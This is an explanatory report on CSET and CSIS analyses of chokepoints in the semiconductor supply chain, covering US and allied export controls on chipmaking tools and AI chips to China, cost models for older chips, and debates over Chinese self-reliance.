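# CSET and CSIS on chokepoints in the chip supply chain and allied export controls

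## How advanced chips are made, and what CSET meant by a chokepoint

A semiconductor chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of electronic circuits on a small piece of material, usually silicon. The most advanced chips hold billions of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out calculations, and they run phones, weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). No country makes these chips alone, because firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe each supply part of what a chip factory needs. China spends more on chips than on any other import, and has heavily subsidised its own industry to rely less on foreign ones.

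Between 2019 and 2022, analysts at two research institutes in Washington argued that this division of labour gives the United States and its allies a hold over China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded at Georgetown University in 2019, studies what new technologies mean for national security. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is an older and broader foreign-policy think tank. Their main papers on the subject, in order of date, are these:

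- December 2019: Saif M. Khan of CSET, in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*, proposed export controls on chipmaking tools.
- February 2020: Carrick Flynn of CSET argued that hardware makes a better target for controls than general-purpose AI software.
- April 2020: Khan and Alexander Mann, in CSET's *AI Chips*, explained why AI needs the newest chips and estimated what older ones cost to use.
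- April 2020: Khan, in *Why AI Chips Matter*, condensed that argument into a short brief.
- April 2020: Khan and Flynn, in a paper for CSET and the Brookings Institution, made the case for keeping China dependent on democracies for chips.
- October 2020: Khan described the US export controls then in force.
- January 2021: Khan, Mann and Dahlia Peterson, in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, mapped which countries led in each part of the industry.
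- January 2021: Khan, in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned the map into a list of chokepoints and a plan for controlling them.
- March 2021: Will Hunt, Khan and Peterson assessed China's progress in building its own tools.
- October 2022: Gregory C. Allen of CSIS, in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, interpreted the controls that the US government had announced a few days earlier.

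### From design to package

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes chip design as mainly an intellectual task and fabrication as mainly a physical one. Fabrication needs a factory, called a fab, that can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. A few firms, notably Intel, both design and fabricate chips. Nvidia and AMD are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay a foundry to make them. A foundry is a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs, and the leading one is Taiwan's TSMC. Khan and colleagues write that a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps to make and crosses borders 70 or more times before it reaches a customer.

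Design starts with a specification of what the chip should do. Engineers then draw a schematic of its components, turn the schematic into a physical layout, and check that the result will work. They did the drawing by hand until the 1970s, but now use electronic design automation (EDA) software because nobody can place billions of components manually. They also license core IP, ready-made blocks of design that fit into many chips. The fab provides a process design kit, a model of its manufacturing process, so that the software produces designs the fab can build.

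Fabrication starts with a furnace that forms a cylinder of silicon, and machines then slice the cylinder into discs called wafers. The fab builds the chips on each wafer one layer at a time. A deposition tool lays down a film, and another tool coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography tool shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate carrying the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist to match. An etching tool carves that pattern into the film underneath. For some layers, an ion implanter embeds atoms in the material instead. The fab cleans off the leftover photoresist, polishes the layer flat and begins the next one. A chip may need dozens of layers, and inspection tools look for errors throughout. CSET calls all these machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME).

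In the last stage, packaging, firms cut the wafer into separate chips, mount each on a frame with wires, seal it in a casing and test it. Packaging takes more labour than the other stages and is the easiest to enter, and Chinese firms already had 14 percent of the market in 2019. AI chips have since made packaging harder because they need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to the research group Epoch AI. The three firms ship the memory to TSMC, which joins it to the rest of the chip in the final package.

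Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or node, by a size in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and each new node fits about twice as many transistors in the same area as the one before. When Khan wrote in January 2021, the most advanced node was 5 nm. China's top chipmaker, SMIC, was producing small quantities at 14 nm, three generations behind.

The node a fab can reach depends most on its lithography. Immersion DUV, which CSET calls ArF immersion after its argon fluoride laser, is the usual method at 45 nm and below. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) is more advanced, and Khan considered it necessary for mass production at 5 nm. Their ranges overlap. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion DUV and brought in EUV for a later version.

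A government usually keeps such tools from a buyer through export licences. The US Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technical data, and a separate "entity list" of foreign organisations that need special scrutiny. A firm whose sale falls under either list may have to apply for a licence. Officials typically approve applications under case-by-case review, according to Khan, but under a presumption of denial they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve.

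In December 2020 the department put SMIC on the entity list, but applied a presumption of denial only to tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm or below. Nearly all the American tools that can make those chips can also make 14 nm chips, so they stayed under the lenient standard. US controls can also cover items that foreign firms make with US technology, under the foreign direct product rule. In 2020 the department used this rule to stop fabs anywhere in the world from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei without a licence.

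### Two conditions and four traits

CSET calls an item a chokepoint if advanced chipmaking requires it and, for now, only the United States and its allies can supply it. China's spending helps explain why so many items qualified, because most of it went to fabs that China then had to equip with foreign machines. Khan reports that 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies went to fabs and 17 percent to chip designers, but only 8 percent to tools and materials.

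The condition of exclusive supply is not strict. Khan and colleagues rated China's ability in each segment of the industry, and counted as chokepoints those where they judged it low, minimal or absent. These ratings are expert judgements about advanced products, so a segment can be a chokepoint even if Chinese firms make simpler products in it. For instance, Chinese firms had 4 percent of the wafer market in 2019, yet the large wafers that advanced fabs use are on the list. A chokepoint can also account for a small share of the industry's value. EDA software contributed 1.5 percent of the value of the whole supply chain, compared with 14.9 percent for fab tools.

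For each item, Khan also names a "minimum viable group", the smallest set of countries that would have to withhold it together for a control to work. He would prefer every producing country to join. The selection below describes the situation as of January 2021.

| Item | Minimum viable group | Did controls already limit China's access? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners (lithography machines) | Netherlands | Yes |
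| Immersion DUV scanners | Netherlands, Japan | No |
| Photoresists for EUV and immersion DUV | Japan, United States, South Korea | For EUV only |
| Atomic layer etching tools, for very fine carving | United States, Japan, United Kingdom | No |
| 300 mm silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | No |
| EDA software | United States | No |

The only items on Khan's full list that the United States could cut off alone are EDA software and certain chip designs. Cutting off any of the listed tools or materials would require the cooperation of at least one other country.

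Khan gives reasons to doubt that software and designs are good things to control. He writes that a chokepoint is more robust if the item is tangible, expensive, and difficult to steal or copy, if making it takes know-how that people learn by practice and cannot simply write down, and if few suppliers exist, especially where high start-up costs and economies of scale keep newcomers out.

EUV scanners have all four traits. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to CSET's supply-chain data, Lin cites a price of $150 million for one machine, which is the size of a bus. ASML sold its first EUV tool in 2010 and took another decade to make the technology ready for mass production. Its mirrors come from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German firms, and its light source comes from its American subsidiary Cymer. Khan therefore thought that the United States or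 Germany could restrict EUV exports by controlling these components, even if the Dutch government declined to act.

ASML also dominates immersion DUV, but Japan's Nikon had 9 percent of the market in Lin's data, which dates from about 2021. Even that small share is enough to undermine a control that the Netherlands applies alone, because Chinese fabs could buy from Nikon instead.

Cutting off photoresist exports would hurt fabs sooner than cutting off scanner exports. A scanner that a fab already owns may run for years after exports stop, but photoresist gets used up. Khan compares it to ink cartridges for a printer, so a cut-off would hurt existing fabs as well as new ones. In July 2019, Japan restricted sales of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea, which put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy. Japan partly relented on photoresists that December, but by then South Korean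 firms were developing substitutes and finding other foreign suppliers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the other restricted materials. The episode supports Khan's point that a cut-off would act quickly, but it also shows how quickly customers start looking for alternatives.

EDA software easily meets both parts of the definition. American firms had 96 percent of the market, and only they sold tools that could design an advanced chip from start to finish. But the software is easy to pirate because it often runs on the customer's own computers. Khan describes piracy in China as rampant, though he notes that foreign fabs may turn away designs made with pirated software because of the legal risk. Fabs in China have less reason to worry about that risk.

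China is the dominant producer of gallium. In the years before Khan's paper, the United States imported all its gallium, half of it from China, but Khan rated the danger of a Chinese cut-off as only moderate. The vast majority of chips use silicon wafers, with gallium compounds reserved for special purposes such as defence and space, and producers elsewhere could expand output several times over. Gallium therefore fails both parts of the chokepoint test, necessity and exclusive supply. Khan's figures for rare earths show that a dominant supplier can lose market share after restricting exports. China briefly curbed rare earth exports in 2010, and its share of world primary production fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018.

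### Why CSET thought AI needs the newest chips

The chokepoints would not matter for AI if older chips, which China could already make in 2020, were good enough. CSET argues that older chips would cost too much to use.

There is no settled definition of an AI chip, as CSET's Hanna Dohmen told the Associated Press. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the term for chips specialised for training or running AI systems. Khan and Mann include graphics processing units (GPUs), which are usually used for training; field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the user can reconfigure; and application-specific integrated circuits, built for one kind of task. AI chips do many calculations at once, while a general-purpose processor does them largely in sequence. They also use less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to handle, and fetch data from memory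 faster. These differences make them tens to thousands of times as efficient as a general-purpose processor for AI work.

Khan and Mann say that the chip must have a specialised design and also be made at a recent node, because older transistors are slower and use more electricity. To quantify this, they built a model that adds the price of a chip to the cost of running it for three years.

The price comes from TSMC's accounts. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, an article from the technology site TechSpot, reproduces part of the calculation. At 5 nm, TSMC had invested $16,746 in its fabs for each wafer they could process in a year. The model writes off about a quarter of the remaining value annually, or $4,235, and adds roughly three dollars of other costs and profit for every dollar written off. That gives $16,988 per wafer and $238 per chip. A wafer at the 16/12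 nm node costs only $3,984, but a chip from it costs more, $331. The same number of transistors takes up more room at that node, so the figures imply only 12 chips per wafer, compared with 71 at 5 nm.

The 16/12 nm chip's purchase price is only about 40 percent higher than the 5 nm chip's. Older chips are uneconomic because of the electricity they use. Khan used the model to compare possible cut-off lines for export controls. If controls covered everything at 45 nm and below, leaving China with older chips, the same work would cost 25 times as much as on 5 nm chips. The multiple falls to 13 with the line at 28 nm, 5 at 16 nm, and less than 2 at 5 nm, so a control that only kept China from 5 nm chips would achieve little. Khan's short brief uses a rounder figure, at least 10 times for "old technology chips", and multiplies it by the gain from specialised design to reach a combined advantage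 of 100 to 10,000 times.

Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, criticized the price half of CSET's model. Scotten Jones had a commercial interest, since his company sells a rival cost model, but his objections are specific. CSET assumed the same ratio of costs and the same profit margin at every node, but margins are lower on new processes and higher on old ones whose equipment has paid for itself. CSET also used the wrong write-off rate, because TSMC spreads the cost of equipment evenly over five years and of buildings over ten. Jones concluded that CSET's prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. Correcting these prices would strengthen CSET's case by making old chips look even worse.

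The assumption of a three-year life seems to err in the same direction. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years, and electricity makes up a larger share of a chip's total cost the longer it is used. Newer chips also look more cost-effective at later prices. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that Nvidia's recent GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, but that figure includes gains from both design and manufacturing, so it cannot confirm CSET's estimate for the node alone.

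The argument is weaker where it moves from "expensive" to "impossible". Khan and Mann write that without state-of-the-art chips it is "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI. A 25-fold difference in cost might justify that. A factor of 5 is a heavy burden for a company, but a government that cares enough can pay it, and a factor below 2 is hardly a barrier. The model also assumes that a buyer can get as many chips as it will pay for. That is no longer true even in the United States, where AI companies cannot get enough chips, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). In a shortage, the number of chips China's fabs can make matters at least as much as the cost of running each one.

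## CSET's proposal to withhold the tools and keep selling the chips

CSET proposed to limit what China's fabs could make by refusing to sell them tools, while still selling finished chips to China's civilian buyers. The proposal took shape over about a year. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, called lithography for nodes of 45 nm and below the "primary choke-point", with deposition, etching and inspection tools as secondary ones. He estimated that without these tools, Chinese fabs would eventually be limited to 90 nm at best. But the brief did not recommend a ban. It listed likely drawbacks, including lost sales, toolmakers moving to countries without controls, and Chinese retaliation, and left weighing them to later work.

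*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, February 2020) added that the tools should be controlled first and the chips only afterwards. Flynn argued that general-purpose AI software was a poor target because companies give most of it away, so controls would hurt American research without stopping the software's spread. Chipmaking tools, by contrast, are large, rare and easy to track. That April, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse to sell China lithography tools for 45 nm and below. Khan's plan of January 2021 extended the proposed controls to materials, software, chip designs and cloud services, and treated the 45 nm line as one option among several.

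### The argument, premise by premise

The case for withholding tools rests on five claims:

1. China's fabs depend on imported tools.
2. China cannot replace those tools with its own for years.
3. Without the tools, China has to import its advanced chips.
4. If China depends on imported chips, democracies can keep them from its military and its surveillance agencies.
5. Toolmakers recover their lost sales, because other countries build the fabs that China cannot.

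There is good evidence that Chinese fabs depended on foreign tools. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90 percent of the world market, and Khan and Flynn put China's share of production at about 2 percent. The US government had also tried something similar in 2018, when it cut off Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker that it accused of stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its machines. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, reports that staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left the same day, and engineers from other American firms and ASML quickly followed. The plant halted operations in 2019.

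Withholding tools would most easily stop a fab that was only partly equipped, but a working fab could keep running the machines it had. Khan and Flynn assumed that Chinese firms could not maintain those machines in the long run without foreign help. Khan later described this outcome as more speculative and noted that Chinese fabs were stockpiling tools.

The same assumption lies behind CSET's estimate that export controls could cut China's share of world fab capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, and its "quality-adjusted" share from 3 to 0.2 percent. The quality-adjusted figure counts transistors instead of wafers, which gives more weight to advanced fabs. Khan and Flynn got the lower numbers by removing all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below. The result is an end point, with no estimate of how soon China would reach it. They also assumed that each site made only its smallest transistors,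 including sizes it had only planned to make, and they counted fabs by the nationality of the owner. If we count by location instead, and assume that American, Taiwanese and South Korean fabs in China can keep buying tools, the quality-adjusted share falls only from 6.1 to 3.3 percent.

Khan and Flynn thought China would struggle to build its own tools because central planning would waste money, China had too few experienced engineers, the machines were extremely complex, and the established firms had too great a head start. China's main lithography firm, SMEE, had reportedly developed a 90 nm tool and planned an immersion DUV tool for 28 nm. Khan found no fab using SMEE's tools for mass production, and expected the planned tool to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of leading machines. He thought China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV tools.

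These forecasts were less certain than they sound. In 2019, Khan had identified practical know-how as China's main bottleneck and admitted that it was unclear how long China would need to acquire it. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* describes catching up as "not impossible" for a country with China's resources, and says that foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, returning engineers, and fabs willing to test Chinese tools would help. Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find such fabs, but a ban on foreign tools leaves Chinese fabs with little else to buy, so it removes one of the obstacles CSET was counting on. Progress since then has been uneven. CSET data show that Chinese firms' share of the market for polishing tools rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, while in CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think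 Tank Says*, two of its analysts still call lithography "the critical chokepoint".

The claim that China would then have to import advanced chips depends on how few firms can make them. Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers with current or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, but only 3 at 5 nm, because a leading-edge fab costs more than $10 billion and must sell a huge number of chips to recover that cost. Firms from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea held 95.3 percent of quality-adjusted capacity at 16 nm and below. The claim's weak point is immersion DUV. Khan recognised that China could still reach 7 nm without the EUV tools the Dutch were already refusing to ship, so he wanted to withhold immersion DUV tools too. Chinese chipmakers have since used them to make chips close to the leading edge by printing each layer in several passes. CNAS (2025) says this is slower and more expensive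 and ruins more chips.

CSET offered less evidence that dependence would provide leverage. It proposed banning chip sales for certain purposes, such as nuclear weapons design or AI-enabled surveillance, and to certain buyers, such as the Chinese military. Khan notes that the US Department of Defense consumes less than 1 percent of the world's chips, and thinks China's military is unlikely to consume much more. A ban on military sales would therefore cost chipmakers little. But it would be hard to enforce, because a small quantity of chips is easy to hide in the enormous civilian trade.

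Finally, CSET argued that toolmakers would lose little in the long run, because the world needs the same number of chips wherever they are made. After the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said "we'll ship it to customer C and country D". But ASML had a substantial backlog of orders for its most advanced machines, while makers of more common tools might have to wait for someone to build a new fab. Khan conceded that expanding fabs outside China could take years if they were already running at full capacity, and that toolmakers would lose the extra sales that Chinese subsidies had created.

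### Why chip sales were to continue

Khan opposed adding a broad ban on chips to the ban on tools, partly because American and allied firms would lose so much revenue. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on those firms' chips, while the Chinese government gave its own industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. Chip sales to China thus helped keep allied firms ahead. Chipmakers could not expect to replace lost Chinese customers, whereas toolmakers that lost a Chinese fab could expect to equip a replacement elsewhere. Khan also thought that narrow controls would give China less reason to retaliate.

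CSET's other concern was import substitution. Chinese companies that could not buy foreign chips would buy Chinese ones, giving Chinese chipmakers income and experience. Flynn's example is the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors to several of China's supercomputing centres. The centres switched to a Chinese design, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2016 to 2018. China may have made the replacement chips with imported American tools, which is why Flynn wanted to control tools first. The case only partly supports the concern about import substitution, because ordinary companies are more sensitive to price and quality than a government funding a prestige project.

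Khan has since rejected a similar argument. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied to sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of its flagship at half the price. One argument for allowing the sales was that they would take customers away from Huawei. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Adamson, Khan and colleagues called this "flawed". They argued that controls on tools already prevented Huawei from making enough chips to meet demand, and that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever Nvidia sold. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) likewise concluded that selling the H200, an older Nvidia chip, would add to China's computing power without displacing Chinese production.

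The point about Huawei's limited output fits the original plan, which allowed for tighter chip controls once tool controls had worked. The point about Beijing fits less well, because if Beijing can reserve customers for Chinese chipmakers, foreign chips never deprived them of as much business as CSET had hoped. The goal had also changed. In the early briefs it was to keep chips away from particular users, whereas Adamson and colleagues wanted to preserve America's lead in total computing power.

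### The decision procedure of 2021

Khan's 2021 plan begins with slowing the construction of fabs. The simplest method is to withhold only lithography tools, because the rest of a fab's production line is useless without scanners. This requires cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. If the Dutch refuse, the United States and Japan can lead controls on other tools, such as those for atomic layer etching and inspection. Khan expected these controls to work for a shorter time, since many of the tools are used at several nodes and China was more likely to be able to make them itself.

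If every necessary country agrees, they can withhold all the chokepoint tools together. Khan described this as insurance, because China could respond to a ban on lithography alone by spending billions of dollars a year on that one problem and importing everything else. The countries could also withhold photoresists and photomasks, and the United States could stop its EDA firms from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. Nobody can design chips for a fab without software adapted to its process design kit.

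If controls on fabs fail or prove politically impossible, the fallback is to slow Chinese chip design by withholding EDA software and licensed designs. Khan was wary of this because American firms would lose revenue and Chinese designers could pirate the software. He saw less risk in withholding the process design kits of leading foreign fabs from Chinese EDA firms, which would then find it harder to improve their products.

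The plan calls for controlling who gets chips only if one of these efforts succeeds. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could then restrict exports from their fabs, or the United States could use the foreign direct product rule, as it had against Huawei. Khan thought the rule would work because no advanced fab could operate without American tools. But he preferred joint controls, since the rule imposes on allies and is difficult to enforce. If China had advanced fabs but still needed foreign designs, the controls would also have to cover those designs.

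A Chinese organisation could get around these controls by setting up a shell company in the United States and renting cloud computing power on chips that it could not legally import. Khan suggested that cloud companies check the identity and plans of customers making very large purchases, and that governments require a licence for cloud access wherever exporting the same chips would need one.

Khan separately proposed monitoring AI chips first and restricting them only if necessary. Sellers would report who bought the chips, which types and how many, including resales within countries of concern. The rules would apply to advanced server chips, since phone chips are too weak to train leading AI systems. Governments could then cut off anyone using the chips for military purposes, or developing AI so unsafely that they might set off a race to the bottom. His example is a foreign government using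 a large AI project to find software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks on the United States and its allies.

### Where to draw the line

A ban on tools needs a threshold, and Khan compared four. The costs in the last column come from CSET's model of older chips.

| Tools withheld for | China's existing capacity in this range | Khan's view of effectiveness | Chinese spending on these tools, projected for 2021 | Cost of using the best chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm |
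|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Significant | Moderate in the near term | $9.6 billion | 25 times |
| 28 nm and below | Small | High, at least in the near term | $7.5 billion | 13 times |
| 16 nm and below | Minimal | High in the medium or long term | $1.1 billion | 5 times |
| 5 nm and below | None | High in the long term, but with perhaps too little impact | $0 | Less than 2 times |

Khan called a 45 nm threshold the boldest option, but thought that 28 or 16 nm would be effective for longer. China's SMIC already had substantial capacity at 40 nm, so a ban on new tools would do little to reduce China's supply of such chips. He treated 5 nm as a fallback in case China learned to make most tools but not EUV. Moving the threshold from 28 to 16 nm would spare toolmakers about 85 percent of the lost sales, but would let China build fabs for considerably better chips. Khan suggested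 offering China a milder ban like this if it ended its chip subsidies.

The 16 nm line is hard to apply to lithography machines, because the same immersion DUV scanner can make chips at 28 nm and at 7 nm. For tools that serve several nodes, Khan proposed basing licence decisions on what the receiving fab makes. He thought a fab was unlikely to pass its tools to another, since they fill whole rooms and toolmakers usually help install them. But a fab could start making more advanced chips itself. Khan's stricter options, inspecting fabs or refusing to supply any firm that owns a fab at 16 nm or below, would deal with this better.

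Export controls achieve little, wherever they draw the line, if officials approve the exports anyway. Khan found that American exports of chipmaking tools to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. By 2018 the rules covered so few tools that firms filed only seven applications to sell them to China, and officials approved all seven.

The rule on lithography also had a hole in it. It covered machines able to print features of 45 nm or less, and defined the smallest feature by a formula: 0.35 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture, a property of the lens. The best immersion DUV scanners use light of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives

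0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm.

On paper, then, scanners that could make 7 nm chips were not advanced enough to need a licence.

Khan and Flynn wanted to close this loophole and set a presumption of denial for the tools on the list. Khan argued that case-by-case review could do almost as much damage to American firms as a strict ban, because customers who face delays and fear refusal look for other suppliers, while China would still get most of the tools. He wanted Congress to check that officials were really refusing licences, and he wanted no controls on items that China could make itself or buy from a country outside the agreement. When the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, foreign firms began serving the customers that American firms had to turn away.

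### What it would cost

Khan proposed compensating toolmakers with public research funding equal to their lost gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of making the goods. A firm that does not build a machine saves the cost of building it, so it loses only the margin.

He projected that fabs in China would spend $13.2 billion on tools in 2021. Firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94 percent of the market and an average gross margin of 45 percent. The annual loss is therefore

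$13.2 billion × 0.94 × 0.45 ≈ $5.6 billion,

or $11.2 billion over two years. Fabs at 28 nm and below accounted for 56.4 percent of the spending, so cutting off only those fabs would cost $6.3 billion.

Khan based the two years on the time it takes to build a replacement fab elsewhere. He started with three years for a new leading-edge fab. He subtracted three months because toolmakers have a backlog of orders to fill, three months because he assumed they would get advance notice of the controls, and six months because they start shipping tools before a fab is finished.

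The total grows in proportion to the delay:

| Years of lost sales | All fabs in China | Only fabs at 28 nm and below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11.2 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 3 | $16.8 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 5 | $28.0 billion | $15.8 billion |

Without the three deductions, the delay would be the full three years. It could last longer, because Khan's estimate ignores the effect of Chinese subsidies. If China was buying more tools than the market needed, other buyers would not replace the excess. The annual loss would also rise if Chinese spending on tools kept growing.

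Other considerations would reduce the cost. The calculation covers all fabs in China, although Khan was open to exempting existing foreign-owned fabs that followed the rules on chip exports. Upgrading an existing fab takes only 12 to 15 months, so some replacement orders could arrive sooner. Khan called the amounts "only illustrative".

The money might also be difficult to spend well. Toolmakers were already investing about $9.4 billion a year in research, and Khan doubted that they could quickly absorb much more. They might have to use some of the public money in place of their own, which would protect their profits without paying for much additional research.

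## Allen's four chokeholds, and whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

In October 2022 the US government adopted much of CSET's programme and also banned sales of the best AI chips to anyone in China, which CSET had opposed. Gregory C. Allen, a former Defense Department official, explained the new rules in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Most of the essay describes what Allen thought the government was trying to do, which he summed up as "strangling with an intent to kill".

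### Four chokeholds and the escape routes they close

Part of the policy had come out on 1 September, when Nvidia and AMD disclosed that they could no longer sell their top AI chips to China. Critics objected that this would hand Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers. Allen agreed that a chip ban alone would make little sense, but he read the full rules, published on 7 October, as four "chokeholds" that had to work together.

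| What the rules withhold | The escape route this closes |
|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Buying them from Nvidia or AMD |
| Design software, and the services of foreign fabs | Designing AI chips in China and having a foreign fab make them |
| Chipmaking tools | Designing with pirated software and making the chips in China |
| Components of chipmaking tools | Building Chinese tools with American parts |

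A chip fell under the ban if it could both do at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition singled out chips meant to work together in data centres, so China could still buy powerful chips for game consoles. Sellers could apply for a licence but faced a presumption of denial. According to Allen, the US government meant to keep the threshold fixed, so that China would fall further behind as chips improved.

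The new rules dealt with Khan's worry about pirated EDA software by putting pressure on fabs. Any fab in the world that made a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer risked losing its American tools. Chinese designers could still use pirated software to design such a chip, but only China's less advanced fabs could make it.

For those fabs, the rules restricted tools for making logic chips (the kind that process data) at about 16 nm and below, along with tools for advanced memory chips. Khan had considered a similar threshold of 16 nm. The rules also barred American firms from selling less advanced tools to fabs already past the threshold, and from sending staff to repair those fabs' machines. Allen concluded that the U.S. government wanted to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business.

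CSET's 2021 study of Chinese toolmakers had already recommended controls on components. It proposed controlling the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics for lithography machines, so that China could not skip years of work by importing them. Allen considered toolmaking the most durable American advantage.

The main difference from CSET's plan is the order. The government imposed all the controls at once, whereas CSET would have restricted chips last, and only for dangerous users.

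### Why the ban covered every buyer

Allen defended the ban on chip sales to civilians by pointing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of giving the armed forces access to the best commercial technology. He also thought bans on military buyers had failed. After the 2015 ban on Intel sales, some supercomputing centres switched to Chinese processors. But the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, which the ban also covered, got newer Intel processors through shell companies and used them to build leading supercomputers.

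Shell companies can evade a wider ban too, and a military laboratory that needs a few thousand chips may still get them. Smuggling enough for a large AI data centre is much harder, as the biggest had over 200,000 chips by March 2025. Allen's argument is therefore a stronger case for limiting China's total computing power than for keeping chips away from its military.

### The gaps Allen wanted closed

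Allen called the policy "astutely targeted", but his recommendations address gaps in it. The controls depended on where a company operated, regardless of who owned it. A Chinese cloud company could therefore buy 10 percent more chips than it needed for data centres in, say, India and smuggle the surplus home. He also wanted every Chinese designer of AI chips on the entity list. Cambricon was not on it, even though its customers included firms that supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military.

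The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, had received more money, but mostly for unrelated duties such as regulating exports of small firearms. Allen asked for more funds and staff, and for help from the intelligence agencies. He also urged the government to win its allies' support, to study China's growing share of older chips, and to check whether military research funding for open-source chip technology was helping China.

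His list omitted a gap in the chip threshold. The ban covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed to meet one of them. CSIS (2025) describes how Nvidia went on selling China slightly weaker chips, which BIS judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models. The government tightened the rules in October 2023. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, thought the weaker chips put his industry at a greater disadvantage than BIS's judgment suggested. He said Chinese firms needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results.

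### Do controls create a protected market?

Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, partly because programmers relied on its CUDA software. The September critics reasonably argued that a ban gave Chinese companies a reason to build an alternative together. Allen called this reasoning "sound" but thought the other chokeholds addressed the problem, because a chip designer gains little from new customers if it cannot get its chips made. Adamson and colleagues later said much the same about Huawei.

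The objection also applies to this answer, because a ban on tool exports gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market too. Allen addressed this version of the objection in late 2024, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

Allen began by showing that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips and make immersion DUV machines before 2025, and to make EUV machines before 2030. But Chinese fabs often ignored this policy and bought American tools because they were better.

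Allen acknowledges that the controls made Chinese companies take self-reliance more seriously. In April 2018 the United States cut off the telecoms firm ZTE from American chips. The next year the memory chipmaker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US controls applied to it at the time. The project occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. Allen thinks the controls made China want its own tools more, but this does not prove that China got them sooner.

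He also points to industries that the United States did not restrict. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any export controls. Tesla's factory in Shanghai gets over 95 percent of its parts locally, and many of its suppliers now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. These cases are good evidence that selling to China does not keep it dependent, but weaker evidence about whether a ban speeds up its self-reliance. Allen argues that the complexity of a technology predicts China's progress better than export controls do, but the United States tends to control the most complex technologies, so the two effects are hard to separate.

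Finally, Allen reports that the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales in China faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. He thinks the likeliest reason is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling before the next round of controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, expected Chinese purchases to fall because fabs were struggling to absorb what they had bought. The figures show that the controls had not yet ruined the toolmakers, but a rush to stockpile is a poor guide to future sales.

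The controls pushed production out of the United States. American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.1 times the value of the tools shipped there from the United States in 2016, and 3.1 times in 2024. Allen attributes much of the original shift to firms legally avoiding rules that applied only to goods leaving the United States.

### The case that fabs are designing out American tools

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) are more pessimistic than Allen, their CSIS colleague. They argue that Chinese fabs are "designing out" American tools, even those the controls do not cover, because Washington might cut off the supply later. The fabs switch to Chinese toolmakers where possible, and otherwise to Japanese, European or other Asian ones.

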